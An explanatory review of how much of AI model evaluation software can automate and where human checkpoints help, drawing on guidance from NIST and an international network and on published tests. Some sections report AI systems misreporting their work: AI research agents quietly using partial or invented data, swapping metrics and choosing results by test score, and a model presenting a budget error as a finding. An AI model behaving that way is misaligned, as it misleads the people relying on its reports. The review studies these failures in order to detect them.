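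Of the 16 failures, 14 were in configuration, so 14% of the 99 requests with a benchmark ended up with a wrong setting. This is a rough estimate of the probability of error in the earlier rule for reviews. The sample is small, and the 85% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 91%. The rate also depends on the mix of requests, because One-Eval already has checked settings for popular benchmarks. A shop that needs an obscure Spanish dataset should expect a higher error rate.

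The test measures whether plans can run, not whether they fit the objective, so it does not show that people should review configuration and leave the choice of benchmarks to the software. It could have caught few bad choices of benchmark, because a request passed the first stage as soon as One-Eval found one candidate. A plan for the shop that contained only an English trivia quiz would have passed. The one failure at this stage was a request too ambiguous for the system to break down.

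Stopping before the run also misses errors that appear only in the answers and scores. Zhou, Woo and colleagues do count these errors for EvalAgent, their pipeline for testing agents.

Nobody edited the plans in the test, so it does not measure the checkpoints' effect. To measure this, Shen and colleagues could have run the same requests through the pipeline with and without a review, then asked the people who wrote the requests whether the plans fitted their purpose. They would also have needed to record how long the reviews took and how often a reviewer made a good plan worse.

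### Designs that wait for less

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a system that builds new benchmarks instead of choosing existing ones. The user provides a goal and a target number of items. One agent divides the goal into one to three subtasks, and others find suitable datasets, decide how many items each subtask gets, write the items and review them. Agents can send a subtask back if no dataset fits it or if the set has a gap, but the workflow has no step where the user approves the subtasks.

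People did review the results in the paper's own tests. The team built 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, and two reviewers labelled 50 items per benchmark. On average, 99.6% of these items matched the intended task and 99.1% passed the check on supporting evidence. Reviewers also checked the reference answers of all the items with help from GPT-6.1-Sol, the model that had built them, and judged 98.2% of the answers correct.

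These are very good results for single items, but checking items one at a time cannot show whether the benchmark covers everything it was meant to test. One of the goals was a medical benchmark in which models weigh competing explanations, update their conclusions after further tests, and account for uncertainty and the limitations of those tests. BenchHarness divided this goal into two subtasks, choosing the evidence that best separates the explanations and updating after new evidence. Neither title mentions the limitations of tests. Some items may well include unreliable tests, but every item could match its subtask even if none did. A doctor who saw the two subtasks before the system wrote 200 items could have quickly asked about this.

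Another experiment in the paper suggests that this early division of the goal matters. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the agent that designs subtasks with a single task, the average score for alignment with the task fell from 100 to 68.8 on one benchmark, from 99.5 to 87.1 on another, and only from 99.2 to 95.8 on a third. Two language models gave the scores, and one of them had also built the items, so the scores are weaker evidence than human ratings.

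BenchHarness can also study a model's wrong answers and write new items based on them. On six benchmarks, models scored 80% to 100% on the original data and 5.8 to 72.7 percentage points lower on the new items. The new items help separate strong models, but the shop may not want a harder test. If its customers ask ordinary questions, a benchmark built around a model's weaknesses could make an adequate model look unusable. The user should probably decide whether to switch this feature on.

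*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), which builds benchmarks for software engineering, requires much more from the person at the start. Bouzenia and Pradel wrote and revised a specification for each of four tasks. The one for tuning compilers, the programs that translate source code for a computer to run, was 2,381 words long. For an item to be accepted, two builds of the same program had to produce the same output. A specification like this settles many matters of purpose before the software runs, but it takes far longer to write than the shop's two sentences and needs an author who already knows what a good test looks like.

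Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom, both from late 2025, test models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. With Petri, a researcher describes situations to explore, such as a customer who pushes for a refund that the policy forbids. One model plays the customer and simulates the tools, another grades the conversations, and the researcher reads the ones that look most worrying. Bloom starts from a description of a single behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it appears. The researcher can try a few scenarios and adjust the description before starting a large run.

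Carl and Zochi are AI research assistants that take a project from an idea to a written paper. They reportedly stop for a person before the experiments, before the writing, and after the draft. The first stop resembles approving the benchmark plan, since it comes just before the expensive step.

| Design | What the person provides | What waits for a person | What the person can read later |
|---|---|---|---|
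| One-Eval | A request in ordinary language, and optionally a dataset | The benchmark plan | The report, the settings and individual answers |
| BenchHarness | A goal and a number of items | Nothing after the start | The finished benchmark |
| Petri | Situations to explore | Nothing after the start | Graded conversations |
| Bloom | A description of a behaviour | Nothing, though a small trial is possible | Scores and conversations |
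| Carl and Zochi | A research topic or problem | Experiments, writing and the final draft | The paper |

Some of these differences make sense. A Petri user is often looking for problems nobody has thought of, so they may learn more from reading conversations than from approving a plan. The shop has a specific question and a fixed budget, which has already been spent by the time the employee reads the conversations.

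### What official guidance asks people to settle first

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its *Best Practice* document in July 2026. It is the Network's first guidance of this kind, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. The document is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, and it leaves most choices other than grading to people. It therefore provides a good list of decisions, but it doesn't discuss which of them a pipeline could take over.

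The Network advises evaluators to establish why they are evaluating before anything runs, because the purpose affects every later choice, including how to score and report the results. Evaluators should then define the capability precisely, state what they are leaving out, and measure its components separately. The shop might define the capability as changing an order in the way the customer wants and the policy allows, over a conversation of several turns. It could leave out angry customers and measure English and Spanish separately. One-Eval's record has no separate field for most of this.

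Evaluators should also consider business objectives. In the Network's example of a hiring tool, one firm might want to miss as few strong candidates as possible, while another might want to let through as few weak ones as possible. The shop has a similar choice between refusing valid refunds and granting invalid ones, and the pipeline cannot infer the shop's preference from a dataset.

The Network wants evaluators to record in writing what each candidate benchmark measures and how that relates to the objective. A benchmark can measure the capability directly, measure something related, or predict an outcome of interest. Ticket-Bench, which uses Spanish football tickets, would only measure something related to the shop's objective. Evaluators should also check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, that it has enough varied items, and that the tested models are unlikely to have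 seen the answers in training. Where possible, they should look at test items by hand. Software could do some of these checks, such as comparing published scores to see whether all strong models get nearly everything right, but someone who knows the customers has to judge whether an item resembles what they ask.

The decision to automate grading is a separate step. The Network is concerned about "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". The shop's pipeline can easily check whether a refund is in the database, so its plan could fill up with refund checks and leave out whether customers understood the explanation they got. In One-Eval, some of this pressure acts before the user sees a plan, because the gallery contains only benchmarks that already run from start to finish. A person who approves a selection from that gallery has not really decided whether automatic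 grading suits the objective.

### What people should look at during and after the run

The Network recommends small runs before a full one, to find bugs and check whether the results are in the expected range. It suggests setting aside two to five items for manual experiments. For the shop, five conversations would cost about $7.50 and might show that the Spanish tools expect English arguments. Such a test seems a better basis for approving a $1,000 run than a list of benchmark names alone.

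Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on different items from those they use for the final score. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With the shop's 228 tasks in the two languages, this split would leave only 46 to 68 for the final score. A result of 77% would then have a margin of error of ten to twelve points, compared with five or six for the full set. A pipeline that applied the split automatically could leave too few tasks to distinguish models with similar scores. If the shop doesn't need to tune the prompts, it should keep all the tasks for the final score.

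After a run, evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures and strange results. Average scores can hide misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. If there are too many transcripts to read, software can search for key phrases, and language models can look for behaviour such as cheating. The Network wants evaluators to compare the output of these scanners, and of LLM judges, with human labels on a representative sample.

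NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives similar advice based on its own experience reviewing transcripts. Its reviewer models worked best when people gave them concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. NIST expects evaluators to keep combining automatic and manual review, for instance by having software choose which transcripts a person should read first. People would still decide what counts as a problem and read the selected transcripts.

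The things to document include the model version and provider, the code version, the prompt templates, the settings that evaluators tried and rejected, and the reason for each change. A pipeline could record most of this as it runs, because it makes the changes itself. The reasons need more care, since a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice.

The Network's glossary also describes preregistration, or agreeing on the objectives and methods before collecting data. In an evaluation, this includes approving the experiments and a draft of the report before work on the tested model begins. This is the closest the document comes to One-Eval's idea of approving reporting preferences, and it changes the earlier conclusion about timing. The employee can easily change the weight of Spanish after the run, but by then they may know which weights put which model ahead and can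 pick the ones that favor a model they already prefer. It is safer to choose the weights before the run and record any later change.

No small team will do everything on these lists. The Network acknowledges this and leaves open which items evaluators should prioritize when time and money are short. A team designing a pipeline with one or two checkpoints has to make that choice.

### NIST's draft and its critics

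The Network's document builds on NIST's own guidance, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff. A final version does not seem to have appeared by early December. The Network's July document still links to the January draft, and an incomplete list of updates from NIST shows no final version.

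The NIST draft covers objectives and benchmark selection, implementation, and the analysis and reporting of results. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should record whether each benchmark measures this directly or serves as a proxy. When they report results, they should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The Network's document does not cover the interpretation of results, so the NIST draft is more useful on reporting.

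A qualified claim for the shop would be "model B completed 76% of our Spanish order changes, with a margin of error of about eight points", or something similar. "Model B is ready for Spanish customers" would go beyond the evidence. Software can insert the margin of error, but the shop should decide whether 76% is good enough for a release.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the objectives should explicitly include reliability. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. They recommend running each task several times, because a model that always fails the same tasks needs a different remedy from one that fails unpredictably. They also want reports to distinguish between software that assists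 a person and software that acts alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first but not the second. In the shop's request, "run our support chat" could mean either. Someone has to settle which one it means before the pipeline sets the number of trials.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which other advocacy groups also signed, places the highest-stakes decisions at the beginning, in the choice of what to measure and why. An evaluation can follow every technical instruction and still miss discrimination if nobody made detecting it part of the objective. NFHA therefore wants legal and compliance teams to help write the objectives. This is a fair criticism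 of guidance for technical staff, and it also applies to checkpoints, because the employee who types the request may not be the right person to approve the plan. In the shop's case, the head of the Spanish support team might notice gaps that the employee would miss.

NFHA also reports that manual checks of the raw data found invented answers and broken prompt templates that automatic scoring had missed. This is the closest thing to evidence in these designs and documents that a human check works. However, it is one organisation's account of one project, and NFHA gives no figures for how many errors the reviewers found or missed, or how long they took.

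NIST has since gone further in starting from objectives. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes NIST's draft four-stage method for building a custom assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

These bodies worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. NIST notes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that an earlier list of practices from the Network reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft. The similar view of Shen and colleagues counts for a little more, because they reached it from the software side. But neither Shen and colleagues nor the Network compares evaluations with and without a human check, so a team that follows their advice is relying on expert judgment about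 where reviews help.

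## Controlled tests: what pipelines get wrong when nobody checks

Two research teams have let software make its own evaluation choices under controlled conditions and recorded which ones went wrong. Unlike One-Eval's 100 requests, these tests also include choices that let the evaluation run without errors but give a misleading result. Nobody reviewed the choices while the software worked, so the tests can't show how many mistakes a checkpoint would have prevented.

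Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source "AI scientists", Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. These systems carry out a machine learning project and write a paper about it, which requires them to choose benchmarks, prepare the data, pick metrics and decide which results to report.

### Twenty benchmarks with meaningless names

Luo and colleagues invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning because, with well-known benchmarks, they would have struggled to tell whether a system picked one because it was easy or because it was famous. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject". The rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth shape is red". The AI scientist must develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

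The team built 20 benchmarks from this task, each slightly harder than the one before. They raised the difficulty only by making the rule more complex, adding symbols or lengthening the rows. The benchmarks had random five-letter names and appeared in a different order in each run. The systems received the names, instructions for loading the data and, in one condition, an invented best earlier score for each benchmark. These scores were lower for harder benchmarks.

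Each system had to pick four of the 20 benchmarks. The stated goal was a method that works across different rules, symbols and lengths, so a sensible choice would include both easy and hard ones.

In 1,000 runs with the earlier scores, Agent Laboratory named its benchmarks 945 times. It chose the first four on the list in 779 of those 945 runs (82.4%). In another 1,000 runs without the scores, the share was 79.6%. A random choice would produce those four about once in 4,845 runs.

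Because the order was random, taking the first four benchmarks gave a random sample and did not favour easy ones. But four benchmarks drawn at random from 20 include none of the five hardest 28% of the time. In the condition without scores, a random sample is defensible because the names mean nothing, though the systems could have loaded the data and looked at it.

Outside the experiment, lists are rarely in random order. If a search for the shop's support benchmarks returns the most downloaded datasets first, the first four will probably all be in English. Software can test whether the model favors the first items by shuffling the list and asking it to choose again. If the plan changes with the order, the reasons given for each benchmark deserve little trust.

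The AI Scientist v2 made a different mistake. It wrote 1,000 research ideas in each condition. The instructions required the ideas to name benchmarks, but only 350 did with the earlier scores and 308 without them. The table shows how hard the chosen benchmarks were.

| Difficulty | With earlier scores | Without earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
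| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The choices were spread fairly evenly without the scores, but almost half were easy benchmarks when the scores were included. This complicates the advice to check whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard, because a pipeline would look up this kind of score to do so, and the score can steer it towards easy benchmarks as well as help it avoid them.

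The instructions may have contributed. They asked for a justification based partly on how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which a person could also read as permission to pick favourable benchmarks. But both conditions had this wording, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own.

### Changes that the papers left out

Luo and colleagues deliberately made some test labels wrong to find out whether the systems used those labels while developing their methods. If 30% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with only about 70% of them. A clearly higher score suggests that the system used the test labels. The team ran each system 20 times, with 20% or 30% of the labels flipped.

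Neither system had looked at the test answers. However, in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset. The reported accuracy went above the ceiling in all five and was 100% in three. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change in data.

Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. In one run, it scored 71% on a subset of the data, just above the ceiling of 70%. In the other run, it invented a dataset, and the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. That run's score of 66% looks normal.

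The shop could use the same trick in its evaluation pipeline by adding ten conversations with the wrong refund amount in the answer key. If a model that refunds the right amount "passes" them, the grader is not comparing the amounts. But the 66% run shows why this test is not enough. To detect invented data, software has to compare the scored items with those in the published dataset, which is easy if both have identifiers.

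Using part of a dataset can be reasonable, since the shop may need to cut tasks to stay within its budget. But someone who cares about the result should agree to the trade-off, and the report should give the number of tasks.

The test of metrics used two equally good measures of success. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. The team could worsen the score on either metric by flipping labels on selected rows. A system biased toward favourable results would then report the metric with the better score.

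Neither system did this. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric the instructions listed first. When the shape metric was first, Agent Laboratory used only that metric in all 20 runs. When the colour metric was first, it used both metrics in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape metric in the other three.

The AI Scientist v2 used both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and only the shape metric in two. In the other 16, it reported only other measures, such as training loss or a metric of its own. The instructions asked for "metrics like" the two named ones, which left a little room for substitutes, but they also required final results on the metrics provided.

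Swapping metrics in this way would be a problem for the shop even if it didn't favor one model. Suppose the plan counts an order change as solved only if all three attempts work, but the code counts it if any attempt works. The report would then make the assistant look much more reliable than customers would find it. Software can compare the metric in the plan with those in the code and the report, as long as the plan defines it precisely.

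### Picking results by their test scores

If researchers use the test split to choose between versions of a method, part of the winning score is luck. Suppose five versions of a prompt all have a true success rate of 77%, and the shop tests each on 228 conversations. If the results vary independently, the best of the five will score about 80% on average. Those extra three points exceed model B's two-point lead under equal weights.

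Both AI scientists have a step that compares several candidate experiments and decides which to build on or report. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. At first, the training, validation and test scores all agreed with this ranking. Then the team reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times. The team ran 200 trials in each condition.

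| System | Candidate | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

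Test scores influenced both systems, but they influenced The AI Scientist v2 much more. In almost half of the trials with reversed scores, it picked the candidate that was worst on everything except the test. Such a candidate should make a researcher suspicious, because a method that fails on its training data is unlikely to do well on new data.

The designer can prevent this failure without knowing the evaluation objective, by keeping test scores away from the step that chooses between versions. This is harder if the pipeline writes and runs its own code, because it can then read any file it has access to. The log should therefore include every run, so that a result chosen as the best of five runs can be reported as such.

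### Detecting the problems afterwards

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find these faults in finished projects. They collected 200 projects for each of the four faults they had studied: poor benchmark selection, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection by test score. Half the projects in each set had the fault. Where a fault was rare or had never occurred, the team inserted it by hand. The detector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

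Its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with logs and code. Accuracy improved for all four faults, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

Even the better detector would create a lot of checking work. It found 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten is faulty, it will flag about 35 of every 100, and only about eight of those will be faulty. Someone has to check all 35, or people will start ignoring the warnings.

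The detector did best on leaked data, with 80% accuracy. A leak is visible in the code, for instance when the training set includes the test set. The detector raised many more false alarms about poor benchmark selection, flagging 42% of the sound choices. This may be because judging a benchmark choice depends on the project's purpose, which is harder to determine from a log.

The result is a strong reason to keep logs and to be cautious about approving finished reports. If the shop's employee sees only the final report, nothing in it may reveal that a metric was swapped or half the data is missing. But the detector was a model, so the experiment does not show how well people would catch these errors from either logs or reports.

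### What older models on an artificial task can show

These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, such as o3-mini, which wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2. Current models are much better at writing code and following instructions, so a pipeline built today would probably have lower error rates. The percentages also come from only two systems, whose designs may have caused some of the errors. A newer model would still select by test score if the surrounding software showed it the test scores and instructed it to pick the best results.

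The systems also differ in purpose. An AI scientist tests its own method and has to produce a publishable result. The shop's pipeline tests other companies' models and gains nothing from any particular one winning, so it has less reason to pick flattering benchmarks. It could still take the first items on a list or use less data to save time, since neither requires a preference for any result.

### EvalAgent and evaluations that work the first time

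A May 2026 test by Zhou, Woo and colleagues at the cloud company AWS comes closer to the shop's situation. They examined EvalAgent, their pipeline for testing agents. The user gives it an agent's code, a record of what the agent did in test conversations, and a request. EvalAgent then plans the metrics, writes a program to compute them and produces a report. It works from "evaluation skills", which are written instructions, code templates and up-to-date documentation for the libraries it uses.

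The team tested it on AgentEvalBench, a collection of 20 agents for tasks such as planning trips, searching for hotels and processing medical documents. Each agent came with one vague and one specific request, for a total of 40 evaluations. The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of evaluations that run without errors and give meaningful results on the first attempt.

For comparison, the team used a single prompt to a language model and three versions of the coding assistant Claude Code without the skills. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two columns cover only the 20 vague requests. A metric class is a unit of code that usually computes one metric.

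| Method | Eval@1 | Metric classes per agent | Evaluations that count keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 17.5% | 4.9 | 12 of 20 |
| Assistant that sees only the agent's code | 60.0% | 7.1 | 12 of 20 |
| Assistant that also sees the agent's records | 35.0% | 7.2 | 7 of 20 |
| Assistant that sees both and plans first | 30.0% | 12.0 | 15 of 20 |
| EvalAgent | 65.0% | 1.4 | 4 of 20 |

The headline improvement from 17.5% to 65% compares EvalAgent with the weakest method. The best coding assistant produced working evaluations in 24 of 40 cases and EvalAgent in 26, which is no real difference in a sample of this size. But Zhou and colleagues note that some of those 24 evaluations ran on simple test stubs instead of the agent's real behaviour, which makes them much less useful. The fairest comparison is probably with the assistant that also planned first, which scored 30%.

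About a third of EvalAgent's evaluations still failed. Nine of the 14 failures came from a missing function that one library needed, and the team estimates that fixing this alone would raise the success rate to 87.5%. A person reviewing the plan could not have spotted the problem, but an automatic test would catch it because the program fails as soon as it runs.

The assistant that planned first often failed in ways that were harder to notice. It misread the format of the records, but its code handled errors so broadly that it gave every agent a score of zero instead of crashing. Someone would notice if every model in the shop's comparison scored zero, but a zero on only one of 12 metrics might just lower the average.

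Without the skills, assistants that planned first also produced 12 or more metrics per agent, many of them for things like response time and the number of tokens (pieces of text a model processes). These are easy to compute but are weak evidence of whether the agent did its job. For the shop, a list like this would make the benchmark plan much longer and make it harder to find the one number that matters, the share of order changes that were right.

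Two of the assistants also failed more often when the team asked for five metrics instead of one. The planning assistant's success rate fell from 50% to 40%, and the rate for the assistant that wrote code directly fell from 55% to 30%. EvalAgent's rate stayed about the same, at 60% for one metric and 65% for five, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its reusable code for reading the records.

### A careful rubric in the plan, a word count in the code

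The planning assistant wrote a 1,031-line plan for evaluating a career adviser. The plan called for an expert to rate the advice from 1 to 5, but the code checked whether certain keywords were present.

To evaluate a trip planner, the same assistant scored itineraries by searching for 30 action verbs. A sentence saying that the museum was closed would score as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. Of the assistant's 20 evaluations, 15 included keyword counts, and five used only keyword counts and simple calculations.

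This matters for checkpoints because an employee usually approves the plan before the code exists, and nothing forces the code to do what the plan describes. In the shop's case, the plan might include "Does the reply explain the returns policy correctly? Score 1 to 5." The employee would be right to approve that. But if the code just looks for the words "refund", "policy" and "days", a reply that contains all three will score full marks even if it gets the number of days wrong.

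Some of this drift seems to occur because pipelines use a simpler method when a better one is hard to get working. In one example from the paper, EvalAgent was evaluating a hotel search agent. When it could look up documentation, it wrote code that called a language model to judge whether the hotel was in the right area. When the lookup was switched off, its code matched the names of a few places in San Francisco instead.

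Asking the employee to approve the code as well isn't realistic. In the same study, three experts each took 68 minutes on average to compare two evaluations of one agent, including the plans and the code. They had at least three years of AI engineering experience, which the shop's employee may not have.

A quicker option is to test what the code does. The employee could write two replies about the returns policy, one correct and one wrong, using nearly the same words. The pipeline grades both before the main run and stops if they get the same score. This takes the employee a few minutes, requires no programming, and would expose any grader that only counts words. A grader could still score this pair correctly and fail on others.

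### Vague and specific requests

The vague request in AgentEvalBench was only to create evaluation code from the agent's code and records, while the specific ones named a goal, such as checking whether an agent had extracted the right medical terms. With two models combined, the single prompt worked in 7.5% of vague cases and 25% of specific ones. The assistant that wrote code directly improved from 20% to 32.5%, while EvalAgent hardly changed, going from 65% to 62.5%.

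EvalAgent's lead in quality was also larger for vague requests. When an automatic assessor compared pairs of evaluations, EvalAgent's win rate against the planning assistant was 97.4% for vague requests and 79.5% for specific ones, counting ties as half a win. So the skills seem to provide sensible defaults when the user gives no guidance, and to help less when the request is specific.

Like One-Eval's 100 requests, this test could not show whether an evaluation served a purpose that the user had not mentioned, so it is not evidence that users can skip explaining what they want.

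The test does show that a good pipeline can produce a reasonable draft for people to react to. People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to write a full specification. A pipeline with strong defaults could draft a plan from a vague request, then ask the shop about the two or three choices that depend most on its purpose.

### Can another model approve the plan?

If a language model could judge a plan as well as an expert, the shop might not need to ask the employee. Zhou and colleagues compared their automatic assessor, Claude Opus 4.5, with the majority opinion of the three experts on 40 pairs of evaluations. For each pair, the assessor and the experts could choose the first evaluation, the second or a tie on each criterion.

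| Criterion | Assessor matched the experts |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the metrics | 97.5% |
| Meeting the user's request | 95.0% |
| Quality of the code | 72.5% |
| Whether the code follows the plan | 60.0% |
| Quality of the plan | 50.0% |

The high agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the experts preferred EvalAgent to the planning assistant in 79.5% of comparisons, so an assessor that picked EvalAgent every time would also have matched them often. Telling three focused metrics from 12 scattered ones is also a fairly easy test of relevance, and agreement might be lower for two plans that both look sensible.

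Pairs of experts agreed on which plan was better 96.7% of the time on average, but the model assessor often disagreed with them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this low agreement to the subjectivity of plan quality, but if that were the reason, the experts would probably have disagreed with each other more often too. The experts had trained together and used the same criteria, which helps, but the assessor also had criteria.

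This weakness was partly specific to one model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the experts on plan quality in 75% of cases, although its agreement on the relevance of metrics was lower than the other model's, at 85%. Both models agreed with the experts in only 60% of cases on whether the code followed the plan. On that evidence, a second model does not reliably catch a rubric that has been reduced to counting keywords, and the test with two known replies looks safer.

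### What current models do better and what they still get wrong

The models in both studies are old, and newer evidence is mixed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives the strongest reason to think that software can take over more of these decisions. It tested models on eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent did all the programming. At least two of the study's 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts was the human baseline.

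The measure compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, and each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95% confidence interval for the computing ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

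Choosing the next experiment is much like choosing the next test, so a pipeline based on such a model might be better than most employees at choosing a sample size or finding out why the Spanish scores are low. But Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance, and each task had a score that measured progress. The shop's pipeline has no such score for whether its benchmark plan fits the release decision.

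The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, with less favourable results. In a first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it graded the output by its standards for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The work on every task would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

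In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot evaluation of other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. The report's main conclusion came from a bad setting, but the evaluation had finished and the report looked normal.

Epoch repeated the exercise a month later with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, although two of them led Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Leading on benchmarks therefore did not mean that a model could do the work unsupervised.

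The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if choosing a question and answering it are different skills. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The choice of a question is also hard to grade. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key, and estimates that researchers agree with that key about 77% of the time.

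None of these tests used an evaluation pipeline, and a political science question differs from a benchmark plan. Still, the results suggest that better models will reduce some kinds of mistakes faster than others. A designer who adds a checkpoint for field mappings today may be able to remove it next year. A checkpoint that asks what the shop wants to decide will probably be useful for longer, because the request does not contain that information.

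### Which failures software can detect

Most of the failures in these tests have a part that software can check and a part that depends on the evaluation objective. The table separates the two parts and lists checks that the shop's pipeline could run.

| Failure | What software can check | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first benchmarks on a list | Whether the choice changes when the list is shuffled | Which parts of customer support the plan must cover |
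| Choosing easy benchmarks | Whether most models already score near the maximum | How hard the shop's real requests are |
| Using less data or invented data | Whether the scored items match the published dataset | Whether a smaller sample is an acceptable saving |
| Replacing a metric | Whether plan, code and report use the same formula | What counts as success |
| Selecting by test score | Whether the selection step had access to test scores | Nothing further |
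| Adding metrics that don't matter | How many there are, and whether any are constant | Which ones would change the decision |
| Counting keywords instead of applying a rubric | Whether a right and a wrong reply get different scores | What a right and a wrong reply look like |
| Setting the token budget too low | The share of runs without an answer | How long an answer the shop would wait and pay for |

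Checking for selection by test score is the clearest case for automation, because the rule is the same for every evaluation and a person reading a plan or a report could rarely tell whether the pipeline had followed it. The choice of benchmarks needs human review much more. The shuffling test can show that a choice was careless, but a plan can pass it with four stable, well-justified benchmarks that are all in English.

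For several of the others, the employee has to supply something once, and the software can then apply it as often as needed. Examples are the two replies about the returns policy and a precise definition of a solved order change. This takes more thought at the start than approving a plan does, but it doesn't depend on the employee noticing an error in a long document.

Software can easily report that 22% of the runs have no answer, and a sensible pipeline would stop there. But the cause could be a token budget that is too low, a failed connection, or a model that really does get stuck on long requests. The pipeline could rerun a few of those conversations with a larger budget to find out. If the answers then appear, the shop still has to decide whether a model that needs so much more text, time and money per customer has passed.

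## Audits of benchmarks: coverage, faulty items and budget limits

The shop's employee can judge a choice of benchmarks only if they know what each one tests, which is often unclear from the name. Some items in a benchmark may also be faulty, and cutting items to fit a tight budget can remove the ones that mattered most.

### What a benchmark's name leaves out

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. They need the idea because nobody can directly observe something like intelligence, or "reasoning" or "safety" in a language model, only answers to questions. Content validity, one part of construct validity, is whether the test items represent all the important aspects of what is being measured. Coverage is much the same idea applied to a whole benchmark plan.

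Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. With a team of 29 experts, they recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored its subject. The main counts were:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten papers had a widely accepted definition.
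- 61.2% described an ability made up of several smaller ones.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The 53.4% is a lenient count because it includes papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. The counts also depend on judgment, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Even so, a pipeline that reads a benchmark's description will often find a vague or disputed account of what the benchmark tests.

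Bean and colleagues give an example of a gap that no description would reveal. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model can do well on those problems and still struggle with larger numbers. A customer service benchmark could have a similar gap if every simulated customer gave their order number in the first message.

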